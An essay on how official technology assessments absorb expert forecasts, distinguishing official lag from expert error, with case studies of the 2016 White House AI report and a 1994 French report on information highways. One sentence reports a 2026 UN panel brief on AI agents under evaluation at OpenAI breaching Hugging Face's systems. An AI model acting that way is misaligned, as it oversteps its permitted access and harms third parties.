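# How government technology assessments take up expert opinion on timelines, and why they fall behind it

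## What official technology assessments are and how they can fall behind

An official technology assessment is a report that a government or intergovernmental body writes or commissions on what a technology can do, will do and may cause. Ministers and legislators rarely have time to read the research on subjects like gene editing or machine learning, so they ask others to review it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, defines an assessment broadly in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects. Members of Congress use the results to direct research money, draft laws and shape national strategies.

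Many of these reports contain a timeline claim, a statement that some technical result will or will not arrive by a certain time. A parliament that expects driverless lorries in five years has to pay for retraining, but it can leave the matter to its successors if it expects the lorries in forty. Assessment writers seldom work out such a date themselves. They take it from specialists, hoping to report the expert consensus, meaning the view that most relevant specialists hold at a given date. A survey is the best measure of that consensus, provided it also shows how far the specialists disagree. A wrong date in an official report can therefore have two different causes. The writers may have passed on a view that the specialists had already dropped, or they may have accurately reported the current view when the specialists themselves were mistaken.

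### Who asks for the report and who signs it

Parliaments often have their own technology assessment body. The members of EPTA, the European network of such bodies, include standing committees of legislators, units inside a parliament's administration and independent institutes with a mandate to advise a parliament. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is part of Parliament's administration. Its staff develop most of the topics, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, but committees, individual members and outsiders can also make proposals. A board of MPs, peers, outside scientists and officials reviews the proposals every quarter. Its party balance roughly matches Parliament's, according to POST's *About our board*. POST then publishes a peer-reviewed briefing and is responsible for its content. The US Congress had a comparable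 body, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has done technology assessments for Congress since 2002.

Academy committees are further from government. The US National Academies are private institutions chartered by Congress, and their main product is the consensus study, a report by an appointed expert committee that must agree on its text. Their *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) is typical. Congress asked for it in the defence act for 2021, the National Science Foundation paid for it, and ten specialists wrote it under the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The committee is responsible for the content, and the report also represents the position of the Academies, but the National Science Foundation does not have to agree with it.

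When an interagency council assesses a technology, the government both commissions and writes the assessment. President Clinton set up the US National Science and Technology Council in 1993 through *Executive Order 12881*, with himself as chair and cabinet members on the council. According to the White House page about the council, one of its functions is to keep science policy consistent with the President's priorities. A subcommittee of officials developed the text of the council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a higher committee concurred, and two White House officials signed the covering letter.

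Foresight units are standing government offices that study possible futures for policymakers. They usually work to a permanent brief instead of being commissioned for each paper, and they publish under their own names, often with a note that the contents are not government policy. For *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (2016), Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta interviewed staff at eleven US agencies and offices, including the Strategic Studies Group, which served the head of the Navy. Some parliaments also have foresight bodies, such as Finland's Committee for the Future and South Korea's National Assembly Future Institute, which both belong to EPTA.

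The simplest arrangement is a mission given to one person. In September 2017 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, for a report on artificial intelligence (AI). Villani had helpers, but the report came out under his name in March 2018, and no committee had to agree to it.

International panels are at the other end of the scale. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Unusually, the panel's findings need no UN approval, according to the background note to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries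 in UN talks on AI, compares the two arrangements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the AI panel and that richer countries fervently opposed this. Company influence is also a worry, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms.

### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

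Sentences about the future in these reports come in three forms that are easy to confuse.

A forecast states what will happen and by when, so anyone can check it once that time has passed. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues define technology forecasting as the prediction of a technology's future characteristics or applications, usually within a window of time, and they sort the federal work they found into windows of up to five years, five to twenty, and twenty to thirty. If the forecaster also gave a probability, the forecast can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone gives a technology a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it fails to arrive and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it arrives, and lower is better. One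 score proves little, because things with a one-in-ten chance do happen, but an average over many forecasts tells good forecasters from bad. Forecasts that give probabilities in words are harder to score, because the reader has to guess the number. In 2016, for example, the National Science and Technology Council called it "very unlikely" that general AI (AI that performs at least as well as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) would exist within twenty years.

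A scenario describes one possible future, without giving its probability, so that officials can test a policy against it. In September 2026, for example, the UN panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel separated what the incident had shown from what might follow. It described how the same mechanisms could do worse damage with more capable agents, but did not predict that they would.

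A programme target is a result that somebody intends to bring about. In 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that the United States should land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The 1969 landing is evidence that the programme worked, but it is poor evidence of Kennedy's skill as a forecaster, because meeting the date depended on Congress granting the money he was asking for. Readers can easily mistake a target for a forecast when the same body issues both. The National Science and Technology Council, which made the 2016 forecast, lists setting national goals for federal science investment among its primary objectives.

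Other statements can't be proved wrong by later events. Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024) opens with a line from the Academies' study that exact prediction of the coming changes in AI and their effects is "impossible", which is surely true. The same committee wrote that many AI experts expected the fast rate of progress to continue "for some time", but it gave no date by which to check this.

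### Official lag and expert error

A dated claim in an official assessment can go wrong in two ways. The first is official lag, the time between a change in expert opinion and its appearance in an assessment. The second is expert error, the gap between what experts forecast and what happened, which an assessment repeats when it reports their forecasts accurately.

Suppose that for some years the median expert has expected a technology to arrive in 2060. In year 0, a new survey finds that the median has moved to 2045. Officials keep quoting 2060 until year 3, when a new report adopts 2045. The technology arrives in 2035.

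- Official lag: year 3 − year 0 = 3 years.
- Remaining expert error: 2045 − 2035 = 10 years.

The lag and the error are both measured in years, but adding them makes no sense, because the lag is how long readers had the wrong document and the error is the gap between two arrival dates. The lag exposed readers to a larger error for a while. Between year 0 and year 3, an official who trusted the old report was planning for a date 25 years too late. Reading the survey would have removed fifteen of those years, but the other ten would have remained whatever the official read.

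A report that lags behind expert opinion can turn out to be more accurate than an up-to-date one. If the technology arrives in 2062, the old report was off by two years and the new one by seventeen. A prompt report reproduces current expert opinion, so its accuracy depends on the experts. If the technology instead arrives in 2035, ten years before the experts' median of 2045, that does not show that they reasoned badly. Half of them expected the technology by 2045, and some of that half may well have said 2035. Readers cannot see this in a report that prints only the median.

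How much a lag matters depends on how fast the field moves, and three years would hardly matter in a report on bridge design. In AI, the UN panel's first report, published in July 2026, put the doubling time for the complexity of tasks that systems can handle at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that pace, a three-year lag covers five to nine doublings, or roughly 35-fold to 500-fold growth.

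### Where delay and distortion enter

When an expert changes their mind about a timeline, the new estimate passes through several steps before it reaches a minister: commissioning, the choice of sources, committee review, clearance, publication and revision. Each step can delay the estimate or change it.

At the National Academies, staff and sponsors settle the wording of a study's task, its duration and its cost before a committee exists. Reviewers later check that the report answers that task without going beyond it, so a committee that wasn't asked for a date has little reason to supply one. Waiting for a request also takes time. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found that agencies begin a forecast either because a routine report is due or because an event forces them to, and in the second case the forecast starts only after the event.

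Next the writers choose their sources. GAO teams use interviews, literature reviews, expert meetings and sometimes a Delphi survey, which questions experts in rounds and shows them the group's earlier answers each time. A dozen interviews can miss a shift that a survey of hundreds would catch, and research takes time to be published. Many of the federal analysts whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed also could not keep up with fast-moving fields, so agencies responsible for watching emerging technologies were concentrating on ones already available.

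Forming a committee takes time before anyone discusses the evidence. The National Academies allow 20 days for public comment on each committee's provisional membership, to check its expertise and balance, according to *Provide Comments on a Project*. The members must then agree on a text, and if they disagree about a date, the text may give only a vague one or none.

The next stage is clearance. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, neither the sponsor nor the public may see a consensus study until anonymous outside experts have reviewed it and the Academies have approved it. In an interagency council, other departments review the draft. They have policies to protect as well as facts to check, so clearance there can change a claim for reasons unrelated to evidence.

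The workforce study shows how long an assessment can take. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) dates the defence act to 1 January 2021, and Congress wanted the report within two years, according to *CIV*, a forum summary of the provision. The committee held its only in-person meeting in March 2023, when the report was already overdue. The news release, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt, 2024), is dated 21 November 2024, nearly four years after the act. The delay did help the report in one way, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a committee that had delivered on time could hardly have taken it into account.

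Every report has an evidence cut-off, after which no new findings are added. The year on the cover can make the evidence look newer than it is. The Academies released the workforce study in 2024, for example, but its official citation gives 2025. Once published, a report becomes more out of date until it is replaced. The Academies correct small factual errors soon after publication, but they do not revise a report that has passed review, even when the science has changed. They may start a new study, which requires a new commission and a repeat of the whole process. The climate panel takes six to seven years to complete a cycle, and its biodiversity counterpart takes three. The UN's AI panel publishes a report every year and short briefs in between. Its next report is due for a meeting in May 2027.

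### Two faults, two remedies

Anyone with a dated survey of experts can measure how far an official report lags behind expert opinion on the day it comes out. A government can reduce the lag by changing its procedures: it can shorten the stages of an assessment, survey experts on a fixed schedule, or publish dated supplements between editions. The Academies' committee asked for something similar when it urged near-real-time tracking of AI progress.

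None of this corrects errors in the expert forecasts themselves. If the officials in the invented case had adopted 2045 on the day of the survey, they would still have been off by ten years, and they would not have known it until 2035. A government has to act before it knows whether a forecast is right, but it can still publish the full range of expert answers, check how accurate similar forecasts were in the past, and test each policy against both an early and a late arrival. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI raises the same difficulty, warning that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

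The remedies can also conflict, because outside review catches mistakes but takes time. Oweke points out that the AI panel's quick briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that the climate panel's long cycles give reviewers time to check drafts thoroughly.

An assessment can be wrong because it lags behind expert opinion or because the experts themselves are wrong. To choose a remedy, a government needs to know which happened, and old reports seldom make that clear. In the introduction to the workforce study, the National Academies committee conceded that language models had come faster than its 2017 predecessor expected, and fully driverless cars more slowly. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell led both committees, and specialists of their rank were up to date on their own field. That points to expert error more than to lag, though only a survey of other specialists from 2017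 could settle it.

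## How one sentence on general AI entered a 2016 White House report

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council wrote on page 7 of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The council presented this as the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" and added that its own Committee on Technology concurred. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called general AI "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, meaning before October 2036.

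The council also printed some of its evidence, and two items are hard to reconcile with "at least decades". A footnote gives 2030 as the earliest expert estimate, and in a survey on page 23, half of the respondents gave general AI at least even odds by 2040.

### Five months of consultation

A subcommittee on machine learning and AI, chartered in May 2016, drafted the report. Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, led it with Michael Garris, a scientist at the Commerce Department's standards institute. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the Social Security Administration.

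Outside experts could contribute at workshops or in writing. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, on subjects from law to safety, each co-hosted by a university or professional body. More than 2,000 people attended. The office also invited written comments and had received 161 when the call closed on 22 July. The covering letter is dated 12 October, so the subcommittee had less than twelve weeks to read the comments, finish the draft and get the Committee on Technology's approval. The National Academies' workforce study took nearly four years, so slow procedure did not cause whatever is wrong with the 2016 sentence.

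The council mentions no poll of the workshop audiences in its account of the consultation. Officials did ask researchers how government could recognise that general AI was getting close. Leading researchers were optimistic that rapid progress would continue, and also stressed that there was "no clear path toward General AI". Someone who sees no clear path may still think a breakthrough within fifteen years quite possible, and the council does not report asking anybody how likely one was.

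Some of the written comments come closer to the council's wording. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, published extracts from those that dealt with long-term AI in an October 2016 post, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, said that most experts thought superhuman, broadly intelligent machines were "decades away and might never be realized". Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Neither extract cites a survey. The council's sentence does not credit Koenig, and the likeness may be a coincidence, but he had already claimed expert agreement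 on "decades" without giving any numbers.

Google and OpenAI also commented. In the passages that MIRI chose, their staff wrote about safety research and gave no date. When the council credited the forecast to "private-sector" experts, it evidently meant experts outside the federal government, since it used the same adjective for the workshop co-hosts, most of which were universities, including the public University of Washington. A reader who took the phrase to mean the companies building the technology would have credited them with a forecast that those passages do not contain.

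### What the footnotes contain

In footnote 14, attached to the sentence, the council reports that expert opinion on when general AI will arrive ranges from 2030 to "centuries from now", but it names no source. The year 2030 was 14 years away in October 2016, so some experts expected general AI well within the 20 years in which the covering letter all but ruled it out. The council did not record how many experts expected it that soon.

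The rest of the footnote is about past over-optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. Early forecasts of automatic translation were also too optimistic. This history was familiar at the time. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, had covered it in an article updated that September, quoting Simon's 1957 claim that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future".

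One page before the sentence on general AI, however, the council had noted that the pace of progress in image recognition surprised AI experts. The best error rate on a well-known test fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against 5 per cent for people. The council left this out of the footnote, which lists only cases in which AI took longer than predicted.

In a footnote on page 23 about how badly forecasters have done, the council cites Carrie Mullins's finding that technology forecasts reaching more than ten years ahead rarely beat a coin toss. It also cites *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which reviews 95 predictions about AI. Two people at MIRI had searched the web for predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found 257, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single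 year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median if a group had answered (Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, 2012). Even without the years beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Armstrong and his colleagues thought the predictions were little better than random guesses. Their explanation was that experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and people who forecast general AI get almost no such feedback.

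The council misreported one result. It wrote that most of the forecasts placed general AI "in the next 20 years", but the reviewers had found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. If most forecasters since 1950 had said general AI was twenty years away, whatever year they were writing in, their forecasts would be close to worthless. A third shows only a tendency, which is a weaker reason to ignore what experts said in 2013.

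The review also wrongly reported no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a post from a research project on the future of AI, traces the error to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both categories. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by type of forecaster, 27 per cent of those from AI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 54 per cent of those from researchers who work specifically on general AI, though the data are sparse. General AI researchers also supplied the largest block of answers in the survey that the council cited.

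### The survey behind the 2040 figure

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran that survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they avoided established terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which respondents might associate with one camp. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption, or ticked "never".

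The questionnaire went to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI and its risks, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom count 170 replies out of 549, or 31 per cent, with anyone who belonged to two groups included in both. The response rate was 65 per cent for the general AI conferences and 10 per cent for the Greek association. As a result, 72 of the 170 replies came from participants in the general AI conferences, and only 29 from the most-cited authors.

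Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to this mixture, arguing that people who work on general AI probably expect it early. They did expect it earlier, with a median year for even odds of 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. The median for all four groups combined was also 2040, which is the figure the council printed.

The council got this median right, though it covers only respondents who named a year and leaves out the 4 per cent who ticked "never". But the council also wrote that 80 per cent of respondents believed human-level general AI would eventually arrive, and no figure in the survey matches that. In one question 17.8 per cent answered that no method would ever contribute to such a machine, and in another 16.5 per cent ticked "never" for the year by which it would be 90 per cent likely. Subtracting either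 figure from 100 leaves a little over 80 per cent. However, someone who ticked "never" for 90 per cent could still think such a machine likely, and few respondents ticked "never" for 50 per cent.

The change of name also matters a little. A machine that can do the work of most professions adequately might still fall short of general AI as the council defined it. If so, general AI should come somewhat later than the survey's dates, which gives some support to the council's caution.

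The council left out the other two medians. The median year was 2075 for a 90 per cent chance and 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, six years after the report came out.

### The odds for 2036

Müller and Bostrom did not ask about 2036, when the covering letter's 20 years run out, but a straight line between two of their medians gives a rough answer. The chance rises from 10 per cent in 2022 to 50 per cent in 2040, which is 40 points in 18 years. By 2036, 14 of those 18 years have gone:

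10 + 40 × (14 ÷ 18) ≈ 41 per cent.

For the most-cited authors, whose medians were 2024 and 2050, the same calculation gives 10 + 40 × (12 ÷ 26) ≈ 28 per cent.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Straight-line chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 31% |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 41% |
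| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 31% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 28% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 41% |

The straight line assumes that the chance grows evenly from year to year, though nobody told Müller and Bostrom that it does. The assumption makes little difference. A bell curve through the same two points gives 39 per cent for 2036, and a constant yearly risk gives 43 per cent. For the most-cited authors, the two curves give about 25 and 31 per cent.

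Even without a curve, the true median probability for 2036 must lie between 10 and 50 per cent. Half of those who named a year put the 10 per cent mark at 2022 or earlier, so they must have seen at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036. Half put even odds at 2040 or later, so they must have seen no more than a 50 per cent chance by then.

Within that range, the 41 per cent is less certain than it looks. The median respondent for the 10 per cent mark may not be the median respondent for the 50 per cent mark, so the figure may not be any respondent's actual view. It is also not the share of respondents who expected general AI by 2036. Interpolation can't repair a poor sample or show whether the respondents were right, but it does show that the one survey the council cited fits badly with "very unlikely". Few people would use those words for a chance of two in five, or even for the 28 per cent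 figure from the most-cited authors.

### How a midpoint became a minimum

The phrase on page 7 is partly consistent with the survey. With even odds at 2040, more than half of the respondents thought general AI would probably still not exist in 2036, so a writer could fairly report a majority view that it was probably more than two decades away.

The council's sentence omits "probably", which changes the claim. The respondents' midpoint was 2040, which was 24 years away and so counts as "decades". But they put as much probability before that date as after it, including a one in ten chance by 2022, and the council turned the midpoint into a minimum by writing "at least". In footnote 14 the council kept the early dates but gave them no weights, so a reader could not tell whether 2030 was the view of one eccentric or of a fifth of the field. The word "consensus" then hid the disagreement altogether.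 Holdren and Smith restored a word of probability in the covering letter, but it was too strong for this survey.

This may all have been unintentional. Staff from many offices contributed text, and different people may have drafted the passages on pages 7 and 23. The Committee on Technology reviewed the whole report and concurred, but its members were officials, and the council cites no evidence from them about dates. Their agreement therefore made the claim more official without adding evidence for it.

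### The case for the sentence

The council had reasons to discount the survey. Two-thirds of the people invited did not answer, and they may have differed from those who did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To check whether non-respondents differed, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer. Three did, and their estimates were slightly early if anything, but three answers are too few to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not make well-founded predictions. According to *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2016 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bostrom thought his respondents had put too little probability on late dates.

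Other polls pointed to later dates. Müller and Bostrom reprint one from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41 per cent of 123 participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41 per cent answered never. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, asked 193 fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. Walsh reports that 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25, and 25 per cent chose never. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than general AI, so the poll is indirect evidence, but it drew on prominent researchers and was only months old when the White House report came out. Walsh's own survey of about 300 AI and robotics researchers, a few months after the report, put a 10 per cent chance of general AI at 2033 to 2035. By that measure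 "very unlikely" within 20 years was a fair description of expert opinion. The council may have been roughly right about the experts, even though the evidence it cited suggested otherwise.

The poor record of AI forecasting, in which Simon and others promised too much too soon, supports two different lessons. If forecasters are usually too early, a cautious official should assume a later date. If they are merely unreliable, the official should widen the range in both directions. The review of 95 predictions is mostly evidence of unreliability, and so is Mullins's coin toss. Both also count against the covering letter, because "very unlikely in the next 20 years" is itself a technology forecast reaching more than ten years ahead. Dafoe and Russell recall a famous sceptical forecast that failed. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and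 Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

The council's best argument, on page 8, was that the policies government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. It argued that the way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on the longer-term ones. If that is right, a twenty-year error in the date for general AI would have mattered little in 2016.

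That "almost" needs defending, however, and the council gave little support for it. How much to spend on long-term safety research and how closely to watch the field plausibly depend on whether the chance of general AI by 2036 is 5 per cent or 40. Dafoe and Russell compared neglecting risks more than 25 years away to ignoring climate change. If the date made no difference to policy, the council could have printed the whole range without weakening its argument.

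### What readers made of it in 2016

Early commentators paid little attention to the date. MIRI, which had spent years arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous, called the report very promising and its recommendations on general AI reasonable. Its post quotes the "at least decades" passage and the one on the survey, a few paragraphs apart, but doesn't comment on how they fit together. MIRI was pleased that the White House had taken up long-term risk and recommended research on it.

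Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved for nearly opposite reasons. In Bundy (2017), *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, written in November 2016, he praised the council for having "wisely" ignored worries about machines overtaking people. He saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. His complaints were about the near term, such as AI causing disruption faster than society adjusts.

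The sharpest criticism came from Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) attacked the report's comparison between the promise of AI and that of mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that the officials had knowingly understated the matter to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence of this. He did not dispute the sentence on page 7. He demanded openness about the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems.

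In a reply to Dafoe and Russell dated 2 November, Etzioni credited the White House report with calming some of the media coverage of Bostrom's work. President Obama gave the same impression as the report in a *Wired* interview, quoted by MIRI, in which he spoke of seeing general AI coming over "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", if it came at all. He too left out the early half of the survey's answers.

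### Watching for milestones

Obama had spoken of looking for benchmarks that would show that general AI was approaching, and the council made recommendations to that end. It treated its forecast as provisional. It wrote that surveys of expert judgement are especially useful when repeated often enough to measure change, and it mentioned prediction markets and the analysis of patents and publications as other methods.

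Three recommendations followed. Recommendation 10 told the subcommittee to monitor developments in AI, report regularly to senior officials, consider reporting to the public, and revise its list of milestones as knowledge advanced and "the consensus of experts changes over time". Recommendation 11 called on the government to watch the state of AI in other countries, and Recommendation 12 asked industry to keep the government informed of its progress, including whether any milestone was likely soon.

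The council relied on its workshops for the milestones. Some researchers would look for success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. Others expected a single method to handle problems that had needed several, or named a specific obstacle, most often transfer learning. In transfer learning, a system applies what it learned on one task to a new one. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French.

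Recommendation 10 is a remedy for official lag, since regular reports would have kept the White House informed of changes in expert opinion without a new commission. But it sets no schedule or method. The council praised repeated surveys as a line of research but did not tell the subcommittee to run one, so officials had no agreed way to measure the changes in consensus they had to notice. They also depended on researchers continuing to publish, and the council warned that monitoring might become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

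## Who was consulted about the internet in 1994

On 28 February 1994 the French prime minister, Édouard Balladur, asked the telecommunications engineer Gérard Théry what France should do about information highways, meaning networks that could carry voice, data and pictures to every user. Théry, the only person Balladur asked, then assembled his own advisers. In 2016, by contrast, the White House took written comments on AI from anyone who sent them.

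*Les autoroutes de l'information* (Théry, 1994) opens with Balladur's letter, printed ahead of Théry's own text. Balladur wrote that Minitel had given France valuable experience of online services for a mass public. Minitel was a small text terminal, connected to the telephone line, on which people looked up phone numbers, checked bank accounts and ordered goods. Balladur also singled out the research and investment of France Télécom, the state-owned company that ran the telephone network. He promised help from the ministries in charge of industry, telecommunications and communication, and suggested that Théry bring in audiovisual specialists and sociologists to judge how users would react. He did not mention the internet or suggest asking anyone who ran or used it. He wanted the final report in five months, by 31 July.

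### Théry and his advisers

Théry had helped to create one of the two assets that Balladur named, and had run the forerunner of the other. Resendem's *Chronologie telematique France*, a chronology of French online services, dates his appointment as director general of telecommunications to 16 October 1974. He held the post until 1981 and spent his whole career in the industry, according to UrduPoint's obituary, *French Minitel Pioneer Dies Aged 88*. Senator Laffitte credited Théry and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing with closing France's gap in telephone infrastructure in his 1997 report for the French parliament's technology assessment office, *Les réseaux grands débits et l'entrée dans la société de l'information*. He also praised the launch of Minitel as the work of an "intelligent monopoly".

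Balladur consulted a pioneer of Minitel, who knew as much as almost anyone about building a national network. Balladur asked him to assess many subjects, including the internet, which was a rival to Minitel.

Théry thanked many people in business, the civil service, government and parliament for answering his questions, but did not name them. He named seventeen contributors and an editor. Pierre Lestrade and Jean-Paul Maury covered the technical side, and Pierre Huet covered the law. Henri Pigeat covered services and content, with a group of seven to help him. Théry mentioned no such group for the technical questions. Two rapporteurs, Alain Bonnafé and Michel Guieysse, turned the contributions into one text.

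Théry gave no employer for any of them, so readers cannot tell whether anyone on the team had worked on the internet. France did have people with that experience. In a footnote he mentioned Rénater, a French university and research network with the same architecture as the internet, but he did not say whether he had spoken to the engineers who ran it.

### Two pages on the internet

People usually quote Théry's statement in the report that the internet's cooperative way of working was not designed for commercial services. Quoted alone, it makes him sound as if he saw little of importance in the internet. But it comes from a passage of about two pages whose heading calls the internet a precursor of the highways.

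Théry begins by praising the network, which had started with the US military, research centres and universities and had spread across the world. Its protocol, the set of rules by which its computers exchange data, was designed to keep working if part of the network was destroyed, and this made the network easy to extend. Companies could use it to try out new products. Because access was cheap and the network was widespread, he thought it was tending to impose itself on other countries and might, "after improvement", become the main American vehicle for the information highways. He counted more than 20 million users and took this as proof of fast-growing demand for a universal network.

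He complained that the internet had no security system, so strangers could intercept and read messages in transit. Congestion could block it for minutes or even hours, and some messages never arrived. It handled live voice and pictures badly. It had no directory of users or services, so people learned of them by word of mouth. The only way to bill customers was to sell subscriptions with a password. Worldwide, its services earned a twelfth of what Minitel earned. He concluded from these limits that the internet could not, in the long term, form the world's highway network by itself.

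Most of the complaints were fair in 1994. The internet splits messages into packets and forwards them without reserving capacity or guaranteeing delivery, so delays and losses followed from the design. The comparison with Minitel is weaker. Minitel brought in 7 billion francs a year, which by that comparison puts the internet at a little under 600 million. But Minitel charged its users through the telephone bill, while much of what people did on the internet was free, so revenue was a poor measure of how much people used it. For that, Théry already had a figure of 20 million users.

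The forecast also depends on the faults lasting. Théry did not argue that they would, and elsewhere in the report he assumed that technology would improve very fast. He wrote that electronic components became a thousand times more powerful every fifteen years, and he expected the cost of a multimedia server to fall from 15,000 francs per simultaneous user to between 600 and 1,200 francs within three or four years. He never applied the same reasoning to the internet's faults. Programmers went on to add encryption, card payments and search engines as software on users' computers and on servers, while the network itself continued to forward packets without guarantees.

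The internet of 1994 did need all those additions, which supports Théry's conclusion if one stresses the words "by itself", but no network of that time, including the one he preferred, could have served the whole world without improvement. He preferred an optical-fibre network built around ATM (asynchronous transfer mode), a switching technique that could maintain the steady flow of data that a voice or video call needs. According to Théry, France Télécom's own research centre had invented ATM.

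His report mixes several kinds of statement about the future, and they turned out differently.

| What Théry wrote in 1994 | Kind of statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can intercept and read internet messages | Description | It was true at the time |
| Once improved, the internet could become the main American vehicle for the highways | Possibility, no date | It did, and far beyond America |
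| The internet cannot be the world network by itself in the long term | Forecast, no date | It became the common network, with security and payment added in software |
| Western countries should deploy ATM within four to five years | Dated forecast | Operators installed it, but it never became the common system from office to home |
| All citizens should have the highways at home and at work by 2015 | Programme target | France missed the date |

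Théry seems to have judged the internet against Minitel. Minitel had a directory, a billing system and a telephone company responsible for the connection, and he listed the internet's lack of each as a fault. In a later chapter, he attributed the internet's success to the lack of an American Minitel. He wrote that a US judge had barred the regional telephone companies from offering such services, and that a subsidised network had filled the gap. On this view, the internet was a stopgap for people without Minitel. Théry did not ask whether people who already had Minitel might want the internet as well.

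Balladur's letter had also biased the comparison against the internet before Théry consulted anybody. In it, he defined the highways by their ability to carry voice, data and images at once, all the way to the user, which the internet of 1994 could not do.

### Three other reports of 1994

In December 1993, the European Union's leaders commissioned a report for a summit in Corfu the following June. Martin Bangemann, a member of the European Commission, chaired the group that wrote it. The European Commission's *Europe and the global information society* (1994) lists nineteen other members. One was the mayor of Barcelona, and the other eighteen ran, had run or were about to run companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, IBM Europe, the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and the pay-television channel Canal+.

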